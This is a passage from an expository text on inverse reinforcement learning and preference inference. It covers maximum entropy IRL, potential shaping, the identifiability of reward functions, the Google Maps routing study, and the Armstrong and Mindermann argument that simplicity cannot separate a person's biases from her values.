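The food-truck model of Baker and colleagues works in much the same way. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule picks the most probable reward function under one particular prior, which strongly favours rewards of zero in most states. Using the rule to break ties therefore amounts to assuming that people care about few things. This assumption, like Lewis's presumption against odd desires, needs some support from something other than the observed behaviour.

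### The most random policy that fits

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Brian Ziebart and colleagues went back to matching feature counts, but chose the most random of the policies that match. Entropy, −Σ π(a given s) log π(a given s), measures how evenly a policy spreads probability across actions. It is zero if the student always goes to the same truck and highest if he is equally likely to go to either. The physicist Edwin Jaynes had argued in 1957 that when several probability distributions fit the data, we should use the one with the highest entropy, because that adds the fewest assumptions to the data.

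The 2008 version also counted randomness in the environment, which made the modelled agent seem to seek out risk. In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues corrected this by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called the result, maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular formulation of the problem. Its policy has the form

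π(a given s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent. Computer scientists call this rule softmax. It looks like the Bayesian model, but the values differ, because the agent no longer expects to act perfectly later on. Q(s, a) is now the reward r(s, a) plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the value of a state is

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ).

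The reward is again a weighted sum of features. To find the weights, the program computes Q and V for its current guess and works out how often an agent with the resulting policy would encounter each feature. It then changes each weight in proportion to the observed count minus the expected count, so the weight rises if the real agent encountered the feature more often than predicted and falls if less often. When the counts match for every feature, the weights also make the recorded actions most probable.

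We can return to the student's ten lunches, leaving out discounting and treating each walk as a single choice to keep the arithmetic short. Each step has a reward of −1 and a Korean lunch is worth 20, so the two-step trip to the Korean truck is worth 18. The program has to learn the value of a lunch from the Lebanese truck, which is ten steps away. It starts with a guess of 20. In each round, it subtracts the expected share of Lebanese lunches from the observed share, multiplies the result by 20, and adds that to its guess.

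| Round | Value of a Lebanese lunch | Value of the trip | Expected share | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Final | 36.5 | 26.5 | 0.70 | 0 |

The answer of 36.5 depends on the numbers we fixed in advance. If the program also learned the reward for a step, and started with every weight at zero, it would settle on about +1 for each step and almost nothing for either lunch. The two trips differ by eight steps but by only one lunch of each kind, so the weight on steps changes fastest. These weights would imply that the student likes walking, yet the program would still predict 7 Lebanese lunches out of 10. Maximum entropy picks out one policy, but here more than one set of weights produces that policy.

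### Two explanations of a choice that looks random

Economists who use dynamic discrete choice derive the same softmax formula in a different way. Rawat and Rust explain that these economists treat whatever only the student can see, such as a short queue, as an extra reward for that option on that day, and assume that he always takes the best option. If the extra rewards are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, his choices will look random to the analyst, with exactly the probabilities given by the softmax formula.

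The other derivation replaces the hidden rewards with a bonus at every choice, equal to σ times the entropy of the agent's policy. An agent who maximises reward plus this bonus also follows the softmax rule. Rawat and Rust describe the bonus as a direct preference for mixing one's choices.

Suppose the student stands midway between two trucks, each worth 20 to him. If he always took the better option, the spot would be worth 20, but with σ at 10 it is worth about 26.9 under both models. In the entropy model, the extra 6.9 is what he gains from choosing at random, and it equals σ times 0.69, the entropy of an even split. In the economists' model, it is what he gains from having two trucks to choose from, because on most days one has a shorter queue.

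*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models match exactly if the hidden rewards average zero and both models use the same σ. The same reward function and discount factor then lead to the same policy. Every possible record of states and actions therefore has the same probability under both models, so no number of recorded lunches could favour one over the other.

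The models still explain Tuesday's Korean lunch differently. In the economists' model, the student had a particular reason for it, which the onlooker could have discovered by looking at the queues. In the entropy model, only chance distinguished Tuesday from Monday, so a record of the queues wouldn't help. In Bayesian IRL, he made a mistake. If the university got rid of the queues, and these were the only hidden reward, the student in the economists' model would go to the same truck every day, while the student in the entropy model would keep alternating. So the onlooker could tell the models apart, but only with the kind of evidence that the original record leaves out.

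Rawat and Rust find the economists' explanation more natural, because it is unclear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own policy. They also mention Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay's explanation that people choose somewhat randomly because finding out about their options takes effort. This seems more plausible than a taste for randomness, although Matejka and McKay worked out their explanation only for single choices.

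Someone who follows Jaynes can reply that the entropy expresses the onlooker's ignorance, not a fact about the student, and that the softmax policy is her most cautious guess. This defence is reasonable, but it turns the reward function into a summary of his lunches, which gives her no grounds for predicting what he would do if the queues disappeared. The economists' model does make a causal claim, but a doubtful one in its simple form, which assumes that the student's hidden reward is independent from one day to the next. That assumption fails if he avoids the Korean truck for a month because he owes money to someone in the queue. Rawat and Rust acknowledge that economists assume independence largely because it makes the computation manageable.

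### Finding routes for Google Maps

Ziebart and colleagues first applied their method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) used the same idea on a far larger scale and tested its model on 10 million trips from outside the training data. The improvement of 16 to 24 percent is in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. The baseline was a system that finds the fastest route and adds hand-tuned penalties for such things as U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, the share of exact matches rose from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of about 16 percent. The 24 percent gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, in nine metropolitan areas only.

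Half of the recommended driving routes therefore still differed from the real ones. Many of the differences were probably small, since a single different turn counts as a failure. When scored by how much the two routes overlapped, a more forgiving measure, worldwide driving results rose from 69 to 72 percent.

This is good evidence that the reward function captures something stable about how people travel. The program learned one set of rewards for stretches of road, rather than memorising whole trips, and used them to find routes between any two places, including on days it had not trained on. If the rewards had merely summarised the training trips, they should not have helped with new ones.

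Google's trip data is weaker evidence about what travellers want, because Google recorded the trips while people were using its app for directions, and some of them may have taken a route because the app suggested it. The researchers also removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, which may have excluded some people who were driving for pleasure. They acknowledge that the model will have learned some rewards that don't reflect anyone's real preferences.

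Some of these are easy to find, because nearly all of the 360 million parameters are separate rewards for individual stretches of road. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, though the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the program gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This reward corrected the mistake in the map and did not reflect a desire to drive past a gate, but it improved the recommendations just as a reward for a real preference would have.

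The study also compared several behavioural models on driving in the nine metropolitan areas. The table gives the best result for each.

| Method | How travellers are supposed to choose | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned penalties | No model of choice | 42.7% |
| Margin rule | They take the best route | 48.5% |
| Bayesian IRL | At each turn they favour the best route onwards, with some error | 49.9% |
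| Maximum entropy | At each turn they favour directions that open up many good routes | 50.1% |
| The researchers' own method | They weigh many routes for the next few turns, and only the best one beyond that | 50.3% |

The last three differ by less than half a percentage point. Barnes and colleagues suggest that their method did best because people plan the nearby part of a route carefully and the distant part roughly. That may be true, but such a small lead is weak evidence for it. The choice between these models still matters for finding out why people drive as they do, because each implies a different reason for the same detour.

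A city that wanted to predict who would use a new bridge could not use rewards tied to individual existing roads. Planners would have to rely on general features such as distance, speed limit and surface. With only such features, the researchers' method matched 46.3 percent of driving routes in the nine areas, compared with 50.3 percent when it could also adjust the rewards for individual roads. About half of its advantage over the hand-tuned system came from those adjustments, which would not help with the bridge.

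## Many reward functions for one behaviour

Many different reward functions produce exactly the same policy, so an onlooker can't work out an agent's reward function from an unlimited record of what it does. She can't do so even if she also knows the agent's environment, discount factor and beliefs, and the behavioural model that links its reward function to its policy. Data from more trips would therefore not necessarily help a planner use Google's rewards to predict traffic over a new bridge.

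### What an unlimited record leaves open

If the agent always takes a best action, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything it does, as it fitted the student's walks. A reward of 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else also fits. As with the student's utility function, a reward function that fits will still fit if we multiply all its numbers by the same positive number.

The onlooker can usually rule out the zero reward if she knows that the agent sometimes takes each of the actions that tie for best. Under the zero reward all actions tie, so an agent that wanted nothing would sometimes take every action available to it. The student never walks into the fountain, so the onlooker can conclude that the student wants something.

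A softmax agent's choices also show how much better one action is than another. If σ is 1, an agent that chooses one of two options 73 percent of the time values it 1 unit more than the other. The onlooker can therefore work out the scale of the rewards, but only if she knows σ, because doubling both the rewards and σ leaves the policy unchanged.

But one reward function fits every softmax agent perfectly, whatever the agent wants. It is the logarithm of the policy itself:

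r(s, a) = σ log π(a given s).

Under this reward, the value of every state is σ log Σ exp(log π(a given s)), which is σ log 1, or zero, because the probabilities add up to 1. The future therefore makes no difference to the agent, and applying the softmax rule to the immediate rewards gives back π. For the student, this is the habit explanation again. The more often he takes a step, the more he likes it, and he would keep to the same steps even if the trucks swapped places. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many IRL methods tacitly assume the agent is short-sighted in this way.

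### Potential shaping

The logarithm is one case of a more general change, which computer scientists call potential shaping. Choose any function h that assigns a number, or potential, to each state, and define a new reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s),

where s′ is the next state. The agent receives the potential of each state it enters, discounted by one step, and pays the potential of each state it leaves. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that this never changes which policies are best. The proof has three steps.

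1. Along any path through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to [γh(s₁) − h(s₀)] + γ[γh(s₂) − h(s₁)] + γ²[γh(s₃) − h(s₂)] + …
2. Each payment cancels the next charge. The first bracket contains +γh(s₁), for instance, and the second contributes −γh(s₁). Only −h(s₀) remains.
3. The agent's choices cannot change the state it starts from. So r′ lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, h(s₀), and the best policy is still the best.

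A softmax agent's policy does not change either. By the same argument, the value of every action in state s falls by h(s), so the factor exp(−h(s)/σ) appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax formula and cancels.

For a softmax agent, if rewards depend only on the state and the action, shaping is also the only change that leaves the policy the same. According to Kang, the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved this for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. In the version by Cao and colleagues, the onlooker may choose any value v(s) she likes for each state, and exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy:

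r(s, a) = σ log π(a given s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

If she sets every value to zero, she gets the habit reward. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to determine. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, and the values of the 10 states provide the other 10. She can tell from the policy how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what follows.

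### A job with a signing bonus

Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B, and in either state it can stay or switch. Its actions always succeed, and the discount factor is 0.5. The reward function r gives 1 for any action that ends in B, including staying there, and 0 otherwise. Shaping r with h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 3 changes the reward for switching from A to B to 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 0 = 2.5, and the reward for staying in B to 1 + 0.5 × 3 − 3 = −0.5.

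| Action | Reward r | Reward r′ | Value under r | Value under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A, stay | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| In A, switch | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| In B, stay | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| In B, switch | 0 | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Each action's value is calculated for an agent that acts as well as possible afterwards. Under both reward functions, the better action in each state has a value exactly 1 higher than the other. So under either one, an agent that always takes the better action goes to B and stays there, and a softmax agent with σ at 1 chooses B 73 percent of the time.

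It would be odd to say that the two agents want the same thing. If A is being out of work and B is having a job, the first agent likes the job. The second mildly dislikes it, but took it for a signing bonus and stays because leaving carries a penalty of 3.

The discount factor can be read as the chance that the world continues after each step. If it rises to 0.9, the first agent still goes to B and stays. The second would lose 5 by staying in B for good but only 3 by leaving, so it leaves. It then remains in A, because the bonus of 2.5 is now less than the discounted loss from leaving again, 0.9 × 3 = 2.7.

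The two agents behave differently because the shaping cancels only at the discount factor we built it for. At any other discount factor g, the second agent behaves as if landing in B were worth 1 − 3(g − 0.5). This value falls to zero when g is about 0.83 and to −0.2 when g is 0.9.

### Watching in more than one environment

Cao and colleagues proved that an observer who watches two softmax agents with the same reward function can recover that function, up to a constant added to every reward, if the agents' discount factors or environments differ enough. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward that includes that agent's unknown state values. Because the agents share a reward function, the two formulas must agree for every state and action. The discount factors or environments differ enough if these equations determine everything except the constant.

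Discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 pass this test in the two-state example. They would fail if the agent's actions did not affect which state came next, because an observer could then learn nothing from its choices about how it valued the states. Paul Rolland and colleagues showed in 2022 how to check a condition of this kind by computing the rank of a matrix.

An onlooker can meet the condition and still learn very little. If she could raise the discount factor only from 0.5 to 0.51, an agent that likes the job would choose B 73.1 percent of the time, and one that took it for the bonus 72.5 percent. She would need more than 20,000 choices to tell them apart with any confidence. If she could raise it to 0.9, the figures would be 73 and 45 percent, and a few dozen choices would probably be enough. Cao and colleagues warn more generally that small errors in an estimated policy can become large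 errors in the reward.

Agents that always take a best action reveal less in each environment. According to Cao and colleagues, Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an onlooker can still recover such an agent's reward, up to an added constant and a positive multiple, if the reward depends only on the state and she watches the agent in several suitably chosen environments.

Behaviour in a single environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward function. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) found necessary and sufficient conditions for this when the environment is deterministic and the agent follows the maximum entropy model, and gave algorithms for testing whether an environment meets them. Cao and colleagues extended part of this work to stochastic environments.

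A deadline can help the onlooker infer the agent's rewards. With many steps left, the agent cares about the future, but on its last step it cares only about its immediate reward and the value of the final state. If the final state is worth nothing, the agent that likes the job chooses B 73 percent of the time on its last step, and the one that wants the bonus does so 92 percent of the time. The onlooker has to know what the final state is worth and assume that the rewards stay the same throughout. In an environment without chance, it is then enough that the agent can stay where it starts and can reach every other state within N steps, as long as she watches it for at least N + 1 steps.

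### Assumptions that do the same work

Instead of collecting more data, an onlooker can restrict what the reward may depend on. Under r, the reward depends only on the state the agent lands in. Under r′, landing in B earns 2.5 if the agent comes from A and −0.5 if it was already in B. She can therefore rule out r′ if she assumes the agent cares only about which state it is in.

This assumption does not always determine the reward. Suppose every morning leads to an afternoon and every afternoon to another morning, whatever the student does. If we add c to the reward of every morning and subtract c/γ from the reward of every afternoon, the changes cancel along any path. An onlooker can't learn from the student's choices whether he likes mornings better than afternoons, because the student never gets to choose between them. Cao and colleagues show that, when nothing happens by chance, the reward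 is identifiable up to a constant if and only if such choices link all the states, directly or through a chain of other states. The assumption is at least testable, because many policies do not fit any reward that depends on the state alone.

Justin Fu and colleagues built a similar assumption into a method called adversarial IRL. One program imitates the agent, and a second scores each move to tell the imitation from the original. The method then tries to split the score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang shows that once the imitation is perfect, the score equals log π(a | s), which an onlooker could have computed from the record. To recover the reward from this score, the method needs the reward to depend only on the state, the environment to be deterministic, and the states to have enough links between them.

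Economists more often use an anchor action, meaning an action whose reward they already know in every state. Write a* for the anchor. The values of the states then satisfy

V(s) = r(s, a*) + γE[V(s′)] − σ log π(a* given s),

where s′ is the state that follows a*. The onlooker knows everything in this equation except V, and it has only one solution. With V in hand, she can calculate all the other rewards from the formula of Cao and colleagues.

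In the two-state example, suppose the onlooker anchors the rewards for staying in A and leaving B at zero. The calculation then yields r, but if she sets the reward for leaving B to −3 instead, it yields r′. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. That is true as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same, since both choices of anchor then lead to the same predictions. At a discount factor of 0.9 they lead to opposite predictions, so the reward for leaving B is a fact about the agent, and the onlooker needs separate evidence for it. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor was replacing the engine, and a company can look up what an engine costs. An economist who assumes that doing nothing is worth zero in every state usually has no comparable evidence.

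### Asking for comparisons

An onlooker may also be able to ask questions. For example, a program can learn a reward function by showing people two recordings of behaviour and asking which is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much could be learned about a reward function from unlimited data of various kinds, including these comparisons. They count one kind of data as no more ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does. They let rewards depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action.

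| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Rewards for steps the agent can never reach, and shaping with the same potential for every starting state |
| Choices between gambles over whole histories | The same, and multiplication by a positive number |
| A softmax agent's policy | Any shaping, and any change that keeps the average reward of each action the same |
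| All the best actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions best |

"Noisy" means that people sometimes pick the worse stretch, and more often when the two are close in value. We learn more from noisy comparisons than from perfect ones. If someone always picks the Lebanese lunch over the Korean one, we learn only that he prefers it, but if he picks it 73 percent of the time, we can also calculate how much he prefers it, as we can for a softmax agent. The calculation depends heavily on knowing the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge.

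In the two-state example, the agent's comparisons of short stretches can distinguish r from r′, although its behaviour could not. If the agent is asked to compare one step of staying in B with one step of staying in A, the step in B is better under r (1 against 0) and the step in A is better under r′ (0 against −0.5), so a single reliable answer shows which of the two reward functions it has. Comparisons of whole histories that start in A would not show this, because shaping changes the totals of all these histories by the same amount.

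The answer helps only if the person compares how good the steps themselves are. If he instead compares how well the agent chose, he will pick the step in B whichever reward function is right, because staying in B is the right decision under both and staying in A is a mistake under both. The onlooker then can't learn from his answer which reward function is right.

Different kinds of data can also complement each other. A softmax agent's policy determines the scale of the rewards, which choices between gambles do not. Choices between gambles can separate the rewards for different outcomes of the same action, which a policy cannot. Skalse and colleagues proved that two data sources together always reveal more about the reward function than either does alone if each distinguishes some reward functions that the other does not. They add that, in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar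 ambiguities, and that data from several environments may help more.

### When the ambiguity does no harm

At a discount factor of 0.5, someone who wants a robot to go where the agent would go can give it either r or r′. Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity harmless when every remaining candidate reward function leads to the same result for the intended use. Nearly all the data sources they studied are good enough to find a best policy in the same environment.

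Perfect comparisons are an exception. If the student always ranks a Lebanese lunch above a Korean one and a Korean one above none, we cannot tell whether he should take a guaranteed Korean lunch or an even chance of a Lebanese lunch or none, because his ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than another.

Ambiguity is more often harmful when the environment changes. Suppose the Lebanese truck comes on half of all days, and a walk to the far side of campus is worth 5 to the student on average. That average is the same whether he values finding the truck at 10 and an empty lawn at 0, or the other way round. If the truck starts to come nine days in ten, the walk is worth 9 to him in the first case and 1 in the second. This freedom to assign different values resembles the one that let us rescale Martin's utilities in the rain and in dry weather.

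Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem has no limit. For any average rewards assigned to the actions whose outcomes now have different odds, some reward function gives exactly those averages in the new environment and still fits everything the agent did in the old one. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on an action's outcome, which seems reasonable for someone who walks across campus hoping to find falafel.

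All these results assume that the agent discounts each further step by the same factor. Many psychologists think people instead discount hyperbolically, dividing a reward t steps away by something like 1 + t. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (a reward of −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). Before he buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once he has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so he would rather go home. Skalse and Abate show that the behaviour of such agents generally reveals too little about their rewards to identify the best policy, even if the observer knows exactly how they discount.

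Some predictions about new situations are safe because every candidate reward function leads to them. The economists Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues investigated in 2021 which predictions these are. For example, if a known bonus is added to the agent's rewards and nothing else changes, an onlooker can predict the effect without knowing which reward function is correct. The new versions of r and r′ still differ by the same shaping, so they still produce the same policy. If landing in A now earns an extra 2, an agent with either reward function will move to A.

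The onlooker may have to act even if the candidate reward functions disagree. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) say that most methods pick one candidate more or less arbitrarily and proceed as if it were correct. They recommend the decision whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose a machine has to choose for an agent without knowing whether the agent's reward function is r or r′. The agent starts in A, and the discount factor is 0.9.

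| What the machine does | Value if r is correct | Value if r′ is correct | Worst possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to B and stays there | 10 | −2 | 2 |
| Remains in A | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The machine should go to B if these are its only options. Lazzati and Metelli use the smallest worst-case loss, here 2, to measure how inadequate the data are for a given purpose. This measure is more useful than the yes-or-no test of Skalse and colleagues, because a loss of 2 may be tolerable where a loss of 200 is not.

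The result depends on which reward functions count as candidates. Large enough potentials could make the worst possible loss in the example as large as we like, so the candidates need some limit. Lazzati and Metelli consider only rewards between 0 and 1. For a softmax agent with σ at 1 in the two-state example, this limit would leave r as the only candidate. Someone with a well-founded prior over reward functions would probably do better to minimise the average loss instead.

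### Differences in desire and differences in notation

Skalse and colleagues judge ambiguity by the reward function's intended use. To test whether two reward functions attribute different desires, we can keep the behavioural model fixed and ask whether they would lead to different behaviour in any environment the agent could face. If they never would, they seem to differ only in notation, like the same distance in miles and in kilometres.

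| Difference | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Every reward doubled, for an agent that always takes a best action | Nothing |
| Every reward doubled, for a softmax agent with the same σ | How consistently it chooses, even in the original environment |
| A liking for a place or a habit of walking there | Paths that lead somewhere else |
| Different rewards for the outcomes of an action, with the same average | Different odds |
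| A liking for the job or for the signing bonus | A different chance that the world continues |
| The same constant added to every reward | An action that affects how long the world continues |

Adding a constant to the reward at every step makes no difference to the agent's behaviour as long as the agent cannot affect how long the world lasts. But if one action ends everything, with no reward afterwards, the constant can determine whether the agent would rather go on or stop. An agent that gets −10 at every step will take that action, while an agent that gets +10 will avoid it.

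Shaping is the hardest case. If the discount factor is the chance that the world continues, an experimenter may be able to change it, and the person who likes the job will then act differently from the person who likes the bonus. But the discount factor may instead measure the agent's own impatience, which perhaps nobody can alter. Suppose also that the rewards attach to moves between states, so that the agent earns 2.5 for getting from A to B by any route. Then, by the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, r and r′ have the same best policies in every environment with that discount factor, however we rearrange the actions and their results.

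By the behavioural test, r and r′ would then describe the same desire. A dispositional theorist can accept this, but a functionalist need not, because desires also affect feelings. If the firm closed and nobody made the employees pay for leaving, the person who took the job for the bonus would presumably be relieved, and the one who liked the job would not.

Someone who identifies desire with the brain's reward system could not tell r from r′ by recording its learning signal after the agent had learned the values of the states. In the standard model, this signal is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. When an agent leaves B at a discount factor of 0.5, the signal is 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 2 under r, and −3 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 under r′. Both equal −1, because the shaping cancels here too. To tell them apart, a neuroscientist would have to record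 the signal before the agent had learned the value of either state, when leaving B would produce 0 under r and −3 under r′.

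## Separating what an agent wants from how well it pursues it

Ellen smokes but says that she wants to quit. Every Sunday she throws away her remaining cigarettes, and every Thursday she buys a new pack on the way to the pub. She may want to smoke, and say otherwise because her friends expect it. She may want to quit but lapse each Thursday out of weakness. Or she may want both, with the desire to quit stronger on Sundays and the desire to smoke stronger on Thursdays.

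An onlooker who knew how Ellen's desires lead to her actions could rule out some of these explanations. If Ellen always does what she most wants, for instance, her Thursdays are not lapses. The results about potential shaping and about watching an agent in several environments all assume that the onlooker knows the behavioural model. An onlooker who doesn't know it has to work out both what Ellen wants and how well she pursues it from a single record of what she does.

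### Desires about desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to smoke, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. A person may also want a particular desire to be the one she acts on. Frankfurt described an "unwilling addict" who wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and who wants to act on the desire to refrain. A "wanton" addict has the same two desires but does not care which one he acts on. A "willing" addict is glad of his craving and would try to renew it if it faded.

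If Ellen is an unwilling addict, she wants both to smoke and to quit, but she sides with the desire to quit. This describes many smokers better than saying they want only one of the two. It is less clear that the desire she sides with is what she *really* wants. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire, and that being about another desire gives it no special authority.

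Offering Ellen a pill that permanently removes her craving may not settle whether she wants to quit smoking. An unwilling addict would presumably take the pill and a willing one would refuse it, but Ellen might accept it on Sunday and refuse it on Thursday. Someone who thinks she wants to quit will call the refusal a lapse, while someone who thinks she wants to smoke will say she gave in to social pressure on Sunday. Both explanations fit her behaviour, so the offer doesn't show which choice was the mistake.

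The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a general version of this point in 2015. He imagined a program with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation. The "easy goal inference problem" is to work out from this table a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. It is easy only in that the program has complete data and never has to predict anything. Christiano argued that nobody knew how to solve even this version, because to do better than the person by her own standards, the program has to know which of her actions are mistakes.

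### A planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated the easy problem mathematically. They define a planner p as a function that takes any reward function R and returns a policy. A person's planner includes all of her good sense and all of her biases, because it covers everything that leads from her reward function to her policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

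Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner is compatible with both. The proof takes one line, because one planner returns π whatever reward function it is given. So if the onlooker assumes nothing about the planner, Ellen's behaviour rules out no reward function.

This is worse than the ambiguity from shaping. An onlooker can often reduce that ambiguity by watching the agent in other environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what Ellen would do in every situation. The consequences are also worse. Suppose an assistant must decide whether to bring Ellen cigarettes or hide them, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The wrong choice could leave her worse off by as much as 2. If any reward function is possible, the assistant can do no better than toss a coin, which limits her worst expected loss to 1. Tom Everitt and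 colleagues proved in 2017 that an agent with no information about the reward function cannot guarantee losing less than half of the maximum.

The table shows five pairs that all produce Ellen's behaviour exactly.

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about Ellen |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible, but gives in to cravings | Health matters more than cigarettes | She wants to quit, and Thursdays are lapses |
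| The same planner, but it treats rewards as costs and costs as rewards | The one above with every sign reversed | She wants to ruin her health, and Sundays are lapses |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |
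| Ignores rewards and follows her actual policy | 0 everywhere | She wants nothing |

The second row works because two reversals cancel. If −p is the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three pairs degenerate.

### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the reasonable pair in the first row. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of the thing being measured. They argued in four steps that Occam's razor would not pick out the reasonable pair.

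1. Take the simplest pair (p, R) that is compatible with Ellen's policy. Applying p to R gives the policy, so a program that prints the pair needs only a short extra instruction to print the policy.
2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair. To get the one in the third row, for example, the program gives 1 to an action if the policy would take it and 0 otherwise, and adds a planner that picks the highest number.
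3. So each degenerate pair is longer than the simplest pair by at most c bits, where c is the length of the extra instructions.
4. A short instruction also turns any pair into its reverse, and repeating it restores the original. So the lengths of a pair and its reverse differ by no more than the length of that instruction.

A difference of c bits can mean a large difference in probability. If each extra bit halves the prior probability of a pair, 20 extra bits make it about a million times less probable. So these four steps do not show that a degenerate pair is at least as probable as the reasonable one. The worry is stronger for the reversed pair, because the program can usually reverse a planner by searching for the smallest value instead of the largest, which takes no extra bits. Simplicity then gives the onlooker hardly any reason to think that a smoker wants to be healthy rather than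 ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. They could not prove this without a precise definition of "reasonable", which would itself go a long way towards solving the problem, but they gave several arguments for it. A reasonable pair has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. In one experiment, after people thought of the last digits of their social security number, those digits affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with people about a well-known puzzle over gambles, some changed their minds about which choice was rational. A reasonable pair therefore seems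 to include many details that Ellen's policy leaves open.

The conjecture is plausible but may not be true of every agent. The shortest program that prints a chess computer's moves probably contains a search procedure and a way of scoring positions, because the computer uses these to choose its moves. They are a fairly reasonable planner and reward function, and together would be about as short as any other pair. If Ellen's brain also computes values and plans separately, the reasonable pair might be close to the simplest and so lose its disadvantage, but its reverse would still be just as short.

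Rival scientific theories can also fit all possible data. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But the choice does matter for Ellen's assistant. The first two rows of the table predict the same behaviour for the rest of her life, yet an assistant who acts on one will hide her cigarettes, and one who acts on the other will buy them for her.

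### What the result takes for granted

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the reasonable pair is the simplest of all if the language abbreviates it to the single symbol "0". They assume a "reasonable" language, meaning one that can express the extra instructions briefly. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large, and computer scientists have not agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

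English has short words for temptation and weakness because its speakers already interpret one another in these terms. "She wants to quit but keeps lapsing" is therefore a short sentence, while English has no ordinary word for a planner that reverses every reward. Choosing English as the measure of simplicity because it makes the first description shorter builds the answer into the measure. Lewis's presumption in favour of natural contents avoids this problem by measuring brevity in the vocabulary of physics, but a reward function and its negative are equally natural in that vocabulary.

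Other measures of simplicity do not help much. Penalising programs that take a long time to run may not rule out the pair in the third row. Its planner would normally have to run Ellen's policy once for every action she might take, but if it can read the program that computes the reward, it can find the policy inside and run it once. We could also require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes the degenerate pairs in the table, but Armstrong and Mindermann suggest getting around the rule by splitting the possible situations into two groups and using a different degenerate pair for each. The rule also does not exclude the reversed pair, whose planner and reward function are about as complex as those of the original.

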